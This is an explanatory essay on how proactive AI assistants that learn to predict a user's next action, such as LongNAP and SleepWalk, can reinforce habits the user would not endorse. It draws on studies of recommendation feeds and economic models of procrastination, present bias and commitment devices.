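# Aligning an assistant with its user's long-term interests rather than their next action

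## How an assistant learns to predict its user's next action

A proactive assistant is a program that offers help before its user asks. It might draft a reply to an email, warn of a calendar clash, or find the files the user will need for the next meeting. Ordinary software waits for a command, so its users have to notice what they need and put it into words. In *Proactive Computing*, a survey of the field, Lee (2026) distinguishes proactive systems, which must decide whether to act on their predictions, from systems that only predict what will happen.

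To help without being asked, an assistant needs a user model, which is a model of one person's habits, circumstances and aims, learned from data about that person. The data can be emails and calendar entries, or a running record of everything on the person's screen. One way to learn from such a record is next action prediction, which means forecasting what this particular user will do next from what she has just seen and done. This method is practical because nobody has to label the right answers, since the record shows within a few minutes what she actually did.

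People do many things they would not want help with. An assistant that treats its predictions of a user's actions as the user's wishes will offer more of whatever the user already does, including bad habits. Building an assistant that serves what its user would endorse after some thought is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

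Suppose a researcher has five days left to revise a paper in response to reviewers' comments. On evenings like this, she says beforehand that she wants to work on the draft, but she opens videos 70% of the time, the draft 20% and a chat with her co-authors 10%. If an assistant can get one thing ready for her at eight o'clock, and its job is to predict what she will do, it should get the videos ready. On most of these evenings, there is some disagreement between what she will probably do, what she chooses, what she says she wants and what she would endorse on reflection.

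### From screenshots to forecasts

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (March 2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues formally defined the forecasting task and built a system for it, LongNAP (Long-context Next Action Predictor). They treat a person's computer use as a sequence of events, each a short description of an action, sometimes with a screenshot. LongNAP reads the last 16 events and writes the next 8 as free text, so it can forecast anything that a sentence can describe.

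Few people would write down everything they do on a computer, so the researchers built NAPsack, a tool that does it for them. On a desktop computer, NAPsack saves screenshots around the moments when the user clicks, types or scrolls. It sends them in batches to a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text), which writes captions such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar". The researchers compared the captions with 354 descriptions they had corrected by hand, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Captions made from a whole ten-minute recording at once scored 0.48. Captions made from shorter segments, cut down to the moments of activity and supplemented with a log of keystrokes and clicks, scored 0.70.

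Shaikh and colleagues drew their main dataset from Screenomics, an existing archive of phone screenshots. They took 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021. These people's data included 1.9 million screenshots and covered about 1,800 hours of screen time, which NAPsack turned into about 360,000 actions. The archive holds no log of taps or typing, and captions made without such a log scored only 0.60 in the desktop test, so the phone labels must contain a fair number of mistakes.

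LongNAP is a modified version of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It has a memory that stores passages of its earlier reasoning along with the events that prompted them. It makes a forecast in two steps, which Shaikh and colleagues illustrate with an example from the first author's own user model, similar to the researcher's evening.

The user browses aimlessly, gets a notification, checks email and reads a set of paper reviews. In the first step, "reasoning to retrieve", the model writes a rough guess (the user may revise the paper) and uses it as a query to search its memory. The search returns notes from earlier occasions, which record that the user procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures, prefers Slack for working with others, and tends to delegate. In the second step, "reasoning to predict", the model revises its guess using those notes and lists concrete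 next actions: scroll through the dashboard of experiments, open Slack, message the co-authors about outstanding tasks.

Then the system waits to see what the user does. A second AI model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the forecast with what happened and scores the resemblance between 0 and 1. A forecast that the user will inspect experiment charts gets about 0.6 if the user did inspect them but clicked on other things along the way. A forecast of music videos gets 0 if the user was debugging code. During training, LongNAP makes several attempts at each forecast, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. The reasoning behind the best attempt goes into memory. The forecasts, the searches and the contents of the memory therefore all depend on this one score.

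### How good the forecasts are

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each of the 20 people on two weeks of data, used the third week for tuning and tested on the fourth. LongNAP scored an average of 0.38. The best alternative that needed no training, Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant past actions added to its prompt, scored 0.27. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same Qwen model, which teaches it to imitate the record directly, scored 0.21. Two of the researchers also compared 300 pairs of outputs by eye, and LongNAP's forecast won 79% of its comparisons.

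The average score falls to 0.30 without the written reasoning and to 0.32 without the memory search, so the gains depend on both. They also depend on the person, with individual scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people with the highest scores used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. A version trained on ten people and tested on five others still beat the best prompted alternative, but only by 13%.

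Because an average similarity of 0.38 is hard to picture, Shaikh and colleagues also count how often a forecast scores at least 0.5, which roughly means that it has the right activities but some wrong details. LongNAP's forecasts reach that score 17.1% of the time, and 26% of the time in the tenth of cases where the model is most confident. The researchers measure confidence by how closely twenty separate forecasts agree.

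Most forecasts miss, so an assistant acting on them in early 2026 would have been a nuisance even to a user who never procrastinates. Accuracy will probably improve, since the base model is small and scores were still climbing when the budget ran out. But better forecasts do nothing for the researcher with the overdue draft, because a strong model would reliably predict the videos and suggest them, where a weak one suggests something irrelevant on some evenings.

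### What the reward leaves out

Each event in the phone data covers about 15 seconds, and the judge scores a forecast over eight events, or about two minutes. The researcher's revisions are due in five days. The score doesn't reflect whether she finishes them or whether she is glad the next morning of how she spent the evening.

A longer horizon would not fix this by itself, because a model that had to forecast all five days would get a perfect score for correctly predicting that she misses the deadline.

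Suppose a simplified judge gives 1 for naming the right activity and 0 otherwise, and nothing on her screen at eight o'clock distinguishes a video evening from a writing evening. A model that always forecasts videos scores 0.70 on average. A model that matches her habits, forecasting videos on 70% of evenings, the draft on 20% and the chat on 10%, scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A model that always forecasts the draft scores 0.20. Training therefore favours the model that always forecasts videos, even though she writes on one evening in five. The effect is milder in practice because the real judge gives partial credit and a real screen usually holds some clues.

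The memory adds to it. "Procrastinates heavily on paper writing" is a perfectly good thing for a user model to know. An assistant could use it to lay out the reviewers' comments at half past seven, before the videos start. Under LongNAP's reward, though, the note earns its place only by making forecasts more accurate, and on this researcher's evenings the accurate forecast is more procrastination. (In the paper's own example the same note led to a forecast of messaging the co-authors, which she might well welcome. The reward is indifferent between the two cases.)

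The search settings also favor habits. LongNAP multiplies each memory's search score by a factor that shrinks with age, to about 61% after one day and 8% after five. If she told her co-authors on Monday that she would spend her evenings on the draft, a note of that would carry little weight by Saturday, while her video watching adds a new note every night. This is sensible for forecasting, since what she did last night is a good guide to what she will do tonight.

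### From forecast to action

Forecasts can do harm once an assistant acts on them. Shaikh and colleagues also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's forecasts to a computer-use agent, a program that can operate a computer as a person would. The agent carries out the forecast actions without being asked. Given the researcher's record, SleepWalk would open the videos.

She could have done that herself with one tap, so the direct damage looks slight. The larger loss is the help she didn't get, because the assistant used its turn on the videos when it could have opened the draft at the paragraph the second reviewer disliked. There is also a risk of a feedback loop, since an assistant's suggestions can change the behaviour it then learns from. A companion program, powerNAP, trains continuously on the user's activity and never clears its memory.

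Shaikh and colleagues train LongNAP to do what a user might do next, and they acknowledge that someone who habitually procrastinates "may not want to use a model that helps them procrastinate". They call this a challenging alignment problem and compare it with two older ones, filter bubbles, in which a social media feed narrows to what a person already clicks on, and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. As a way forward, they point to recent work that interviews people about what they want from their feeds, but they did not try this with LongNAP. Their experiments measure how well the system forecasts and don't test whether SleepWalk made anyone better off.

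### Proactive assistants in late 2026

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), a forerunner of LongNAP by several of the same researchers, describes a user model made of written statements about a person, inferred from screenshots. The person can edit or delete these statements. Research since then has taken several approaches, and some of it is motivated by the same concern about habits.

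Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, argue that AI systems tend to repeat what users already do, even when it conflicts with their needs. Their example is a student who has ChatGPT do the homework but wants to learn the subject. Their system infers motives that would explain scattered pieces of behaviour, and an agent named Dawn uses those motives to propose actions. Twelve people let Dawn observe their computer use for at least four days and then rated its proposals on 35 tasks. They judged proposals that drew on inferred motives significantly better at meeting their underlying needs, and no less useful in the moment. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant can serve a user's underlying needs without giving up immediate usefulness.

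Other researchers take the user's needs as given and try to meet them sooner. In *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), Hu, Lyu and colleagues built an agent, ProAct, that uses the idle time between conversations to predict what its user will ask next and prepare material. It interrupts the user only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. In 200 test scenarios, it cut the number of conversational turns by 14.8%. The user in these tests was a program with a list of needs that the researchers had fixed in advance, so no need could arise that the user would later regret. Benchmarks are also growing. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, contains 72,511 user intentions across 52 apps.

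Timing is hard even when the goal is clear. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models could notice when someone wearing a headset had finished one step of a physical task, so that the assistant could give the next instruction. No model was clearly best, and the researchers concluded that much more progress was needed before trials with users would be worthwhile. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, 16 people wrote alongside proactive AI partners for a week. The help worked best when it respected what they were trying to do at that moment and left them in control.

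Companies have released proactive assistants before these questions are settled. In May 2026, Hu and colleagues observed that always-on agents such as OpenClaw still acted mostly on schedules and routines set up by their users. Meta released its assistant Muse in mid-September, and it was still at the top of the App Store six weeks later, according to Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). OpenAI launched its "dots" on September 29 and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it promised assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In October, Anthropic opened a waitlist for a preview of Claude Duet, limited to paying subscribers in the United States (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026).

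Much of what these products do is uncontroversial. A dot can detect that a television its owner recently bought has dropped in price, and start a refund request once the owner approves. Siegler, an investor and blogger, values such assistants for tedious jobs that would otherwise be left until too late, a very different use from SleepWalk and the videos. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that their unprompted research is read-only. Rules like these protect a user's money, accounts and files, but they would not stop an assistant from showing a video to someone who meant to be writing.

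## Predicted, chosen, stated and endorsed preferences

Shaikh and colleagues write that once a user has a good LongNAP, "we can anticipate what they want and ...". LongNAP learns only from what people did, so inferring what they want requires a further assumption. That assumption is easy to miss because "what they want" can mean at least four things in ordinary English.

A user's *predicted preference* is what someone assumes she wants because a model forecasts that she will do it. For the researcher at eight o'clock, that is watching the videos. The predicted preference depends on the model as well as on her, since a model with access to her calendar might forecast something else for the same evening.

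Her *revealed preference* is what an observer takes her to want because she chose it. Economists infer it from many choices by looking for a ranking of the options that would explain them all. On one evening in five, the model predicts videos and she opens the draft, so her choice can differ from the prediction. What her choice reveals also depends on which options she had. If she works on the draft while her internet connection is down, she reveals nothing about how she ranks it against videos.

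Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants when someone asks. Beforehand, she says she wants the draft, but at eleven at night she might say she wants one more video.

Her *endorsed preference* is what she would stand by after informed and unhurried reflection. (Philosophers disagree about what such reflection involves, but the cases below don't depend on the details.) Usually this will be the draft too. But suppose the second reviewer has asked for a three-day analysis that only one of her co-authors can run. If she thought it through, she would open the chat tonight and ask for it, even though this is the act she does least often and one she has never mentioned.

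Shaikh and colleagues introduce the forecasting task with a similar, smaller example. A user snoozes the alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, and the model forecasts another snooze. The same user presumably set the alarm the night before, intending to get up when it rang.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction in economics between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, and normative preferences, which represent that person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same. This is reasonable when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but much less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because surveys show that workers on average think this is safer than a diversified fund.

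Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests: she passively accepted a default, the options were complicated, she had little experience of the consequences, someone was marketing to her, and the benefits and drawbacks came at different times. At least two apply to the researcher's evening. The next video starts by itself, and the reward for writing comes days after the effort, so present bias (giving extra weight to whatever is immediate) can reverse a plan to write.

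An endorsed preference is close to a normative one, but the standard is the user's own judgement. If a climber understands the risks and still wants to climb after thinking it over, climbing is her endorsed preference, even if an outsider thinks it is against her interests.

### Three test cases

The example of the researcher makes the problem look simple, because the right suggestion for her is usually some kind of work, but other people are harder to help.

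A man scrolls through a feed in bed until one in the morning and wishes he didn't. Any decent model will predict the scrolling, and he chooses it in the sense that nobody makes him. He says he wants to stop, and he would say so again after thinking about how tired he has been all week. His words are a better guide than his behaviour, though they may be a little too strict, since he might endorse twenty minutes of scrolling.

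A lawyer leaves a contract untouched until Thursday because the other side's amendments arrive on Wednesday night, and she would have to redo anything she drafted earlier. On a screen recording she looks just like the researcher. She may even tell a colleague that she really ought to get started, because people say such things. But she endorses the delay, so here the forecast makes a good suggestion and her words would mislead. Her reason for waiting may never appear on her screen, which Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge is a narrow proxy for a user's wider circumstances. An assistant that treated every postponement as a lapse would pester her for three days. (The "procrastination paradox" that Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe is a different problem, about a formal reasoner that never presses a button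 because it trusts its future self to press it.)

A consultant reopens her laptop at nine every night, once her children are asleep. A model predicts this, she chooses it, and if asked, she says she wants to get ahead on the next day's work. If she looked back honestly over the past year, she would wish she hadn't spent most of those evenings working. An assistant that learned from her behaviour and then checked with her would still have the next slide deck ready at nine. It would do better to keep quiet, or to find an hour for the slides the next morning.

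So the aim is not productivity. An assistant that always steered its user towards work would suit the researcher and do the consultant harm.

| | Predicted | Revealed | Stated | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, most evenings | videos | videos | draft | draft, or asking a co-author for help |
| Man scrolling in bed | scroll | scroll | stop | stop, or scroll briefly |
| Lawyer with a contract | wait | wait | start soon | wait |
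| Consultant at nine | work | work | work | rest |

### Evidence from social media feeds

Those people are invented. Much of the evidence that real people's predicted, chosen, stated and endorsed preferences differ comes from social media, where algorithms have been learning from users' behaviour for years.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and installed a browser extension that recorded posts from the accounts they followed and from X's algorithmic "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, then compared the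 result with each user's own ranking of the values. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.15). It promoted posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing care for others. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

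It is less clear that users' own behaviour caused this. Most of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded agreed with people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for likes and reposts in both parties. Replies were the exception, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. They made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm sends them more. They say this still needs a causal test, and it rests on only 961 engagement events from 149 people. The figures for likes and reposts are evidence against the claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article on the study, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

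It is also unclear what the mismatch means. Someone who values caring might reply to a cruel post because of that value and later endorse the reply, but still not want to see ten more cruel posts. People also might not endorse a feed sorted by their stated values. The team has built a browser extension that sorts feeds this way, and Epstein told Stanford HAI that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

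*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an earlier study of the same platform, surveyed Twitter users about the posts themselves. They only slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement algorithm picked to those in a chronological feed, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it picked. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

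Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared how young American adults engaged with news posts with what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more.

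We can't estimate from this study how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who had one, and their final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24. Their threshold for a gap was also easy to meet. A participant had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality type of post after giving that type one coin or less, when an even split would have given every post only 1.25 coins.

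The interviews are more informative. Each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and built that person an ideal feed from 15 posts. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-ranked feed than random feeds did, a medium-to-large difference (Cohen's d = −0.67). Four participants' feeds did resemble the engagement ranking. Two of them had reasoned as a social media company would, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable. A person can therefore state a sincere preference and still make choices that don't satisfy it. The exercise measured what participants thought someone else should see, which may be more high-minded than what they would want for themselves.

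*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people on how acting on different kinds of preference affects users. The researchers trained one model to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. The comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models picked different articles. People who got an "actual" recommendation chose to read it 52% of the time, against 40% for an "ideal" one, and they enjoyed it more (4.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). People who got an "ideal" recommendation felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.9 against 3.2) and that their time was well spent (4.3 against 3.9).

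Neither kind of recommendation scored higher on every measure. Enjoyment matters, and a person could reasonably endorse an evening of celebrity gossip. But a system trained only on clicks would not have detected the benefits of the "ideal" articles. The participants rated the articles straight after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have given the same ratings a week later.

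### The argument and its weak points

These distinctions support a short argument against letting next action prediction decide what an assistant suggests:

1. Training rewards the assistant for matching what its user does, and the assistant suggests what it forecasts.
2. What the user does sometimes departs from what she endorses.
3. Suggesting an act makes her more likely to do it.
4. So when she is prone to a lapse, the assistant makes the lapse more likely.

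The LongNAP reward applies only to the forecaster, which doesn't suggest anything. Training the forecaster to be more optimistic would make the assistant worse at helping, because an assistant that wrongly expects the researcher to be writing would miss the chance to step in before she procrastinates. The error is offering the forecast as the suggestion, as SleepWalk does. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant that uses forecasts to understand its user and chooses its suggestions in some other way.

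Some economists would deny that her behaviour departs from what she really wants. They would argue that saying she wants to write has no consequences, whereas choosing videos over the draft does, so we should believe the choice. Beshears and colleagues agree that we shouldn't take self-reports at face value, but they think it would be strange to work out someone's true preferences without considering that person's own view. They also point out that self-reports can help to predict later behaviour.

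They cite a survey at one company in which two-thirds of the employees who responded said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. These employees may not have meant what they said. Their figures for American smokers are harder to dismiss, because 70% said they wanted to quit and 41% had gone without cigarettes for at least a day in the past year while trying to. The economists' objection does hold for the lawyer, whose behaviour is a better guide to her preferences than her words, but the argument only requires that people sometimes lapse.

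Suggesting videos to the researcher may make a difference even if the researcher was likely to open them anyway, because people are surprisingly responsive to what someone puts in front of them. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that switched their retirement plans from voluntary to automatic enrolment. Under the voluntary system, 25% to 43% of employees had joined six months after starting work. Under the automatic one, 86% to 96% were in the plan, although anyone could leave. Some people put off changing a default, and some take it as advice. SleepWalk would also present the researcher with a default, since the video it chose would already be playing.

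Ordinary recommendations also affect choices, though less than defaults do. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that, on Netflix, recommending a title to an average user nearly tripled the chance that the user would watch it. The additional effect of aiming titles at particular users was nearly seven times as large, because the people the algorithm picks out respond more strongly than average. This is worrying if a model has learned a user's weaknesses. However, most titles start with a very small chance of being watched, and a choice that is already likely cannot triple in probability.

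Suppose that a suggestion changes the researcher's mind on one in ten of the evenings when she would have done something else. Suggesting the videos raises their share of evenings from 70% to 73% and lowers the draft's from 20% to 18%, while suggesting the draft raises its share to 28%. Of the ten-point difference in the draft's share, two points come from the bad suggestion and eight from missing the good one. Over the five evenings before her deadline, the difference between the two assistants amounts to half an evening of work on the draft. The one-in-ten figure is made up, and nobody has measured it for an assistant like SleepWalk. But whenever a user already lapses on most evenings, a good suggestion can help much more than a bad one can hurt.

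The same process can reinforce good habits. If the researcher wrote on 70% of evenings, the assistant would open the draft for her and she would write slightly more.

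## Why people put off what they mean to do

In the morning a researcher wants to write, but at eight o'clock she opens videos. What an assistant should do about this depends on why it happens. *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim, 2008) describes procrastination as doing a task later than you thought you would and later than you wish you would. A lawyer who waits for the other side's amendments does her work no later than she expected or wishes, so by this definition she isn't procrastinating, however late she starts.

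### Discounting and preference reversals

Economists usually start from discounting, which means giving less weight to costs and rewards the further away they are. In the standard version, exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same factor δ (between 0 and 1) with each day of delay. If u₀ is how good or bad today is, u₁ tomorrow, and so on, then a plan is worth

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

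Each day counts δ times as much as the day before it, whether the two days are this week or next year. A person who discounts like this never changes her mind just because a date has come closer.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They say that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that when April 1 arrives, most people would put the work off and do eight.

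Two other formulas allow for this. In hyperbolic discounting, something t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is simpler. It keeps the exponential formula and multiplies everything after today by one more factor, β:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the person has a present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger one.

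In the April example, a person prefers to wait if eight hours on the later date seem less unpleasant than seven on the earlier one. That happens when they give the later date less than 7/8 (0.875) of the weight they give the earlier one. The table gives this relative weight for three people with made-up discount rates.

| | On February 1 | On April 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 a day | 0.87 | 0.87 | eight hours both times |
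| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 a day | 0.89 | 0.78 | seven hours, then switches to eight |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = ½, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | seven hours, then switches to eight |

A more patient exponential discounter would choose seven hours both times, but no value of δ makes her switch.

The researcher's evening works the same way. Suppose writing takes 6 units of effort tonight and brings a benefit of 10 later, with β = ½ and δ = 1. In the morning, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the evening of writing is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2, and she sincerely wants to do it. At eight the effort is immediate, so the same evening is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1, even though she has learned nothing new. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such cases from the long-run point of view, as if β were 1, but whether her morning preference should take priority over her evening one is a philosophical question.

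### One task, four dates, three people

The harm present bias does depends on whether people anticipate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes she will have no present bias in future, and sophisticated if she predicts it correctly. They illustrate the difference with someone who must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect which Saturday she chooses.

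With β = ½ and δ = 1, a cost on a future Saturday feels half as large as it is:

| Saturday | Cost of writing today | How the later dates feel today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, 4, 6.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4, 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | none left |

A consistent person has no present bias. She compares 3 with 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday.

A naive person compares a loss of 3 today with 2.5 next week, so she goes to the film and plans to write next Saturday. On the second Saturday she compares 5 with 4 and postpones writing to the third. On the third she compares 8 with 6.5 and waits again. On the last Saturday she has to write, at a loss of 13. Each time she postponed, the loss seemed small because she believed she wouldn't postpone again.

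A sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would compare 8 with 6.5 and wait. So if she put off the report on the second Saturday, she would end up writing it on the fourth, which feels like a loss of 6.5. Writing it on the second Saturday loses her only 5, so she will do it then. Knowing this, on the first Saturday she compares 3 today with 2.5 next week and goes to see the film. She writes the report a week later and misses a film worth 5.

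Without a final date, the naive person might never finish. Asheim gives an example in which a task costs 1 now and brings 5 at the next stage, with δ = 4/5 and β = ½. Doing it at once is worth 1, doing it one stage later is worth 1.2 and doing it two stages later is worth 0.96. At every stage, she therefore wants to postpone it exactly once. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's later model of partial naivety, a small error about herself is enough to keep her postponing. If she expects her future β to be above 5/8, she believes that she will act at the next stage, and so she delays forever. Someone who admits to procrastinating a bit may therefore still need help.

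### What each type needs from an assistant

The naive person's mistake is a bad forecast, and LongNAP makes forecasts. If an assistant convinced her on the first Saturday that she would otherwise put off the report until the fourth, she would compare 3 with 6.5 and write it that day.

The assistant's forecast changes what she does. If the assistant is going to warn her every week, she will act on the second Saturday's warning, so telling her on the first Saturday that she will end up writing on the fourth would be false. The honest forecast is that she will write next week, and when she hears it she goes to the first film. An honest assistant that she trusts therefore makes her act like a sophisticated person, who misses a film worth 5 rather than one worth 13.

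A useful forecast for the researcher might be that she has written on one in five evenings like these, so she should expect to write on about one of the five evenings left before the deadline. If the evenings are independent, there is a 33% chance that she won't write on any of them (0.8⁵). This forecast uses the same user model that would lead SleepWalk to open the videos.

Predicting weakness can also backfire. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the example so that a person has a coupon for just one of the four films, which are now immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The consistent person waits for the best film. The naive person means to wait but gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so she would not wait on the second, when 5 now beats half of 8. Knowing that, she does not wait on the first either, because 3 now beats half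 of 5, and she sees the worst film. Similarly, telling the researcher at eight that she will be watching videos by ten anyway might persuade her to start watching at once. So an assistant should be more willing to predict that a user will delay unpleasant work than that she will give in to temptation.

A sophisticated person can already predict her own behavior, but she can use a commitment that restricts her later choices, such as asking the assistant to block video sites until ten. On the first Saturday, a commitment doesn't help the report writer, because she wants to write on the second and knows that she will. A week earlier, when all four dates are still in the future, it would let her bind herself to the first Saturday and give up 3. For the same reason, the researcher's assistant should offer the block in the morning.

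A naive person has no use for the offer because she expects to behave well without it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that commitment devices therefore never affect naive people in their model, provided people don't bind themselves when indifferent. The researcher's statement that she *wants* to write doesn't show whether she is naive. To find out, an assistant would have to ask what she *expects* to do tonight and compare her answer with what she does.

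In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested the theory's prediction that naive people finish later than sophisticated ones. Students had to stuff envelopes on one of three Tuesdays, with 20 letters on the first, 35 on the second and 60 on the third. They were paid £8 at the end whichever day they chose. The researchers measured present bias through choices about money. They classed a present-biased student as sophisticated if she described herself as someone who delays things, and as naive otherwise. The 31 sophisticated students finished significantly later than the 18 naive ones, the opposite of the prediction.

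Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains this, since people who often procrastinate know it and keep doing it. The measure may also be flawed, because a student who denies being a procrastinator may be right. With 49 people, the study hardly refutes the model, but it is a reason to doubt that self-knowledge is enough to stop people from procrastinating.

### Self-imposed deadlines

For two decades, the best-known evidence on commitment was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) by Ariely and Wertenbroch. In its proofreading experiment, 60 students supposedly had three weeks to correct three texts. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, one chose its own and one had a single deadline at the end. The paper reported that people impose deadlines on themselves, but these help less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. Students with evenly spaced deadlines made an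 average of 136 corrections, compared with 71 for those with only the final deadline.

These results are no longer usable. The journal retracted the paper on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*). In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had found in the data file that 18 of the 20 students in the final-deadline group had the same scores as another student on all three texts. Only 12% of the students' estimates of their working time were round numbers, compared with 85% in a replication. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same researchers present evidence that someone altered 13 students' grades in the paper's other main experiment. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepts that much or all of the data is false and asked for the retraction. Ariely writes in *An Update* (2026) that he cannot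 answer the questions raised from his records or memory.

In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) recruited 124 people for the proofreading task and doubled the original pay and penalties, to 20 cents per error found and $2 per day late. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did, choosing dates that averaged 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. The type of deadline had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. An earlier run with 120 people gave much the same result.

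Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as the original ones, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Many participants also dropped out, and even the group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only 52% of its texts. But they describe a 2011 experiment that supports their finding, in which Burger, Charness and Lynham offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets. An early deadline has a drawback, since it stops people from waiting for a better time to do the work.

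It is clearer that people want deadlines than that deadlines help them. An assistant that offered to set deadlines could be popular without helping its users get more done.

Present bias does not easily explain this. In the four-date example, a fine of just over 1 for missing the first Saturday is enough to make either biased person write the report that day, because a cost of 3 now feels smaller than half the total of 5 and the fine. If present bias were the main problem, moderate penalties ought to help. Perhaps $2 a day was too little to matter for a tedious job, or many of those who finished late had other reasons.

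### Other reasons for delay

People can also put things off because they are too optimistic about how long work will take or how much time they will have. A researcher may think that her revisions will take six hours when they will take twelve, or that nothing else will come up on Thursday. She would then keep falling behind her plans even if she had no present bias.

Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, designed an experiment to separate the two causes. In the morning, participants divided a set of tasks between later that day and two days later. In the evening they could move tasks to the later date, unless they had made the morning's choice binding, which could require them to do extra tasks. At the start of the second week, the researchers showed some participants how much work they had put off and how far they had missed the bedtimes they predicted.

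Someone who was over-optimistic about her time should make more realistic plans after seeing her records. Someone with an unrecognised present bias should still put tasks off, but become more willing to commit herself in advance. Breig and colleagues found both responses among people who had put off work in the first week. They compared each of these people who saw their records with a similar person who didn't, and classed 39% as over-optimistic, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither. The individual labels must be rough because they are based on one week's change, but over-optimism seems to be at least as common as present bias. It also helps explain why only 20% of participants would pay for commitment, since people who expect to have plenty of time see no need for it.

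A forecast helped the naive report writer by showing that next Saturday would turn into the one after. Breig and colleagues offered only one later date in their experiment, so there was no further delay to warn anyone about, and information doesn't get a present-biased person to work sooner there.

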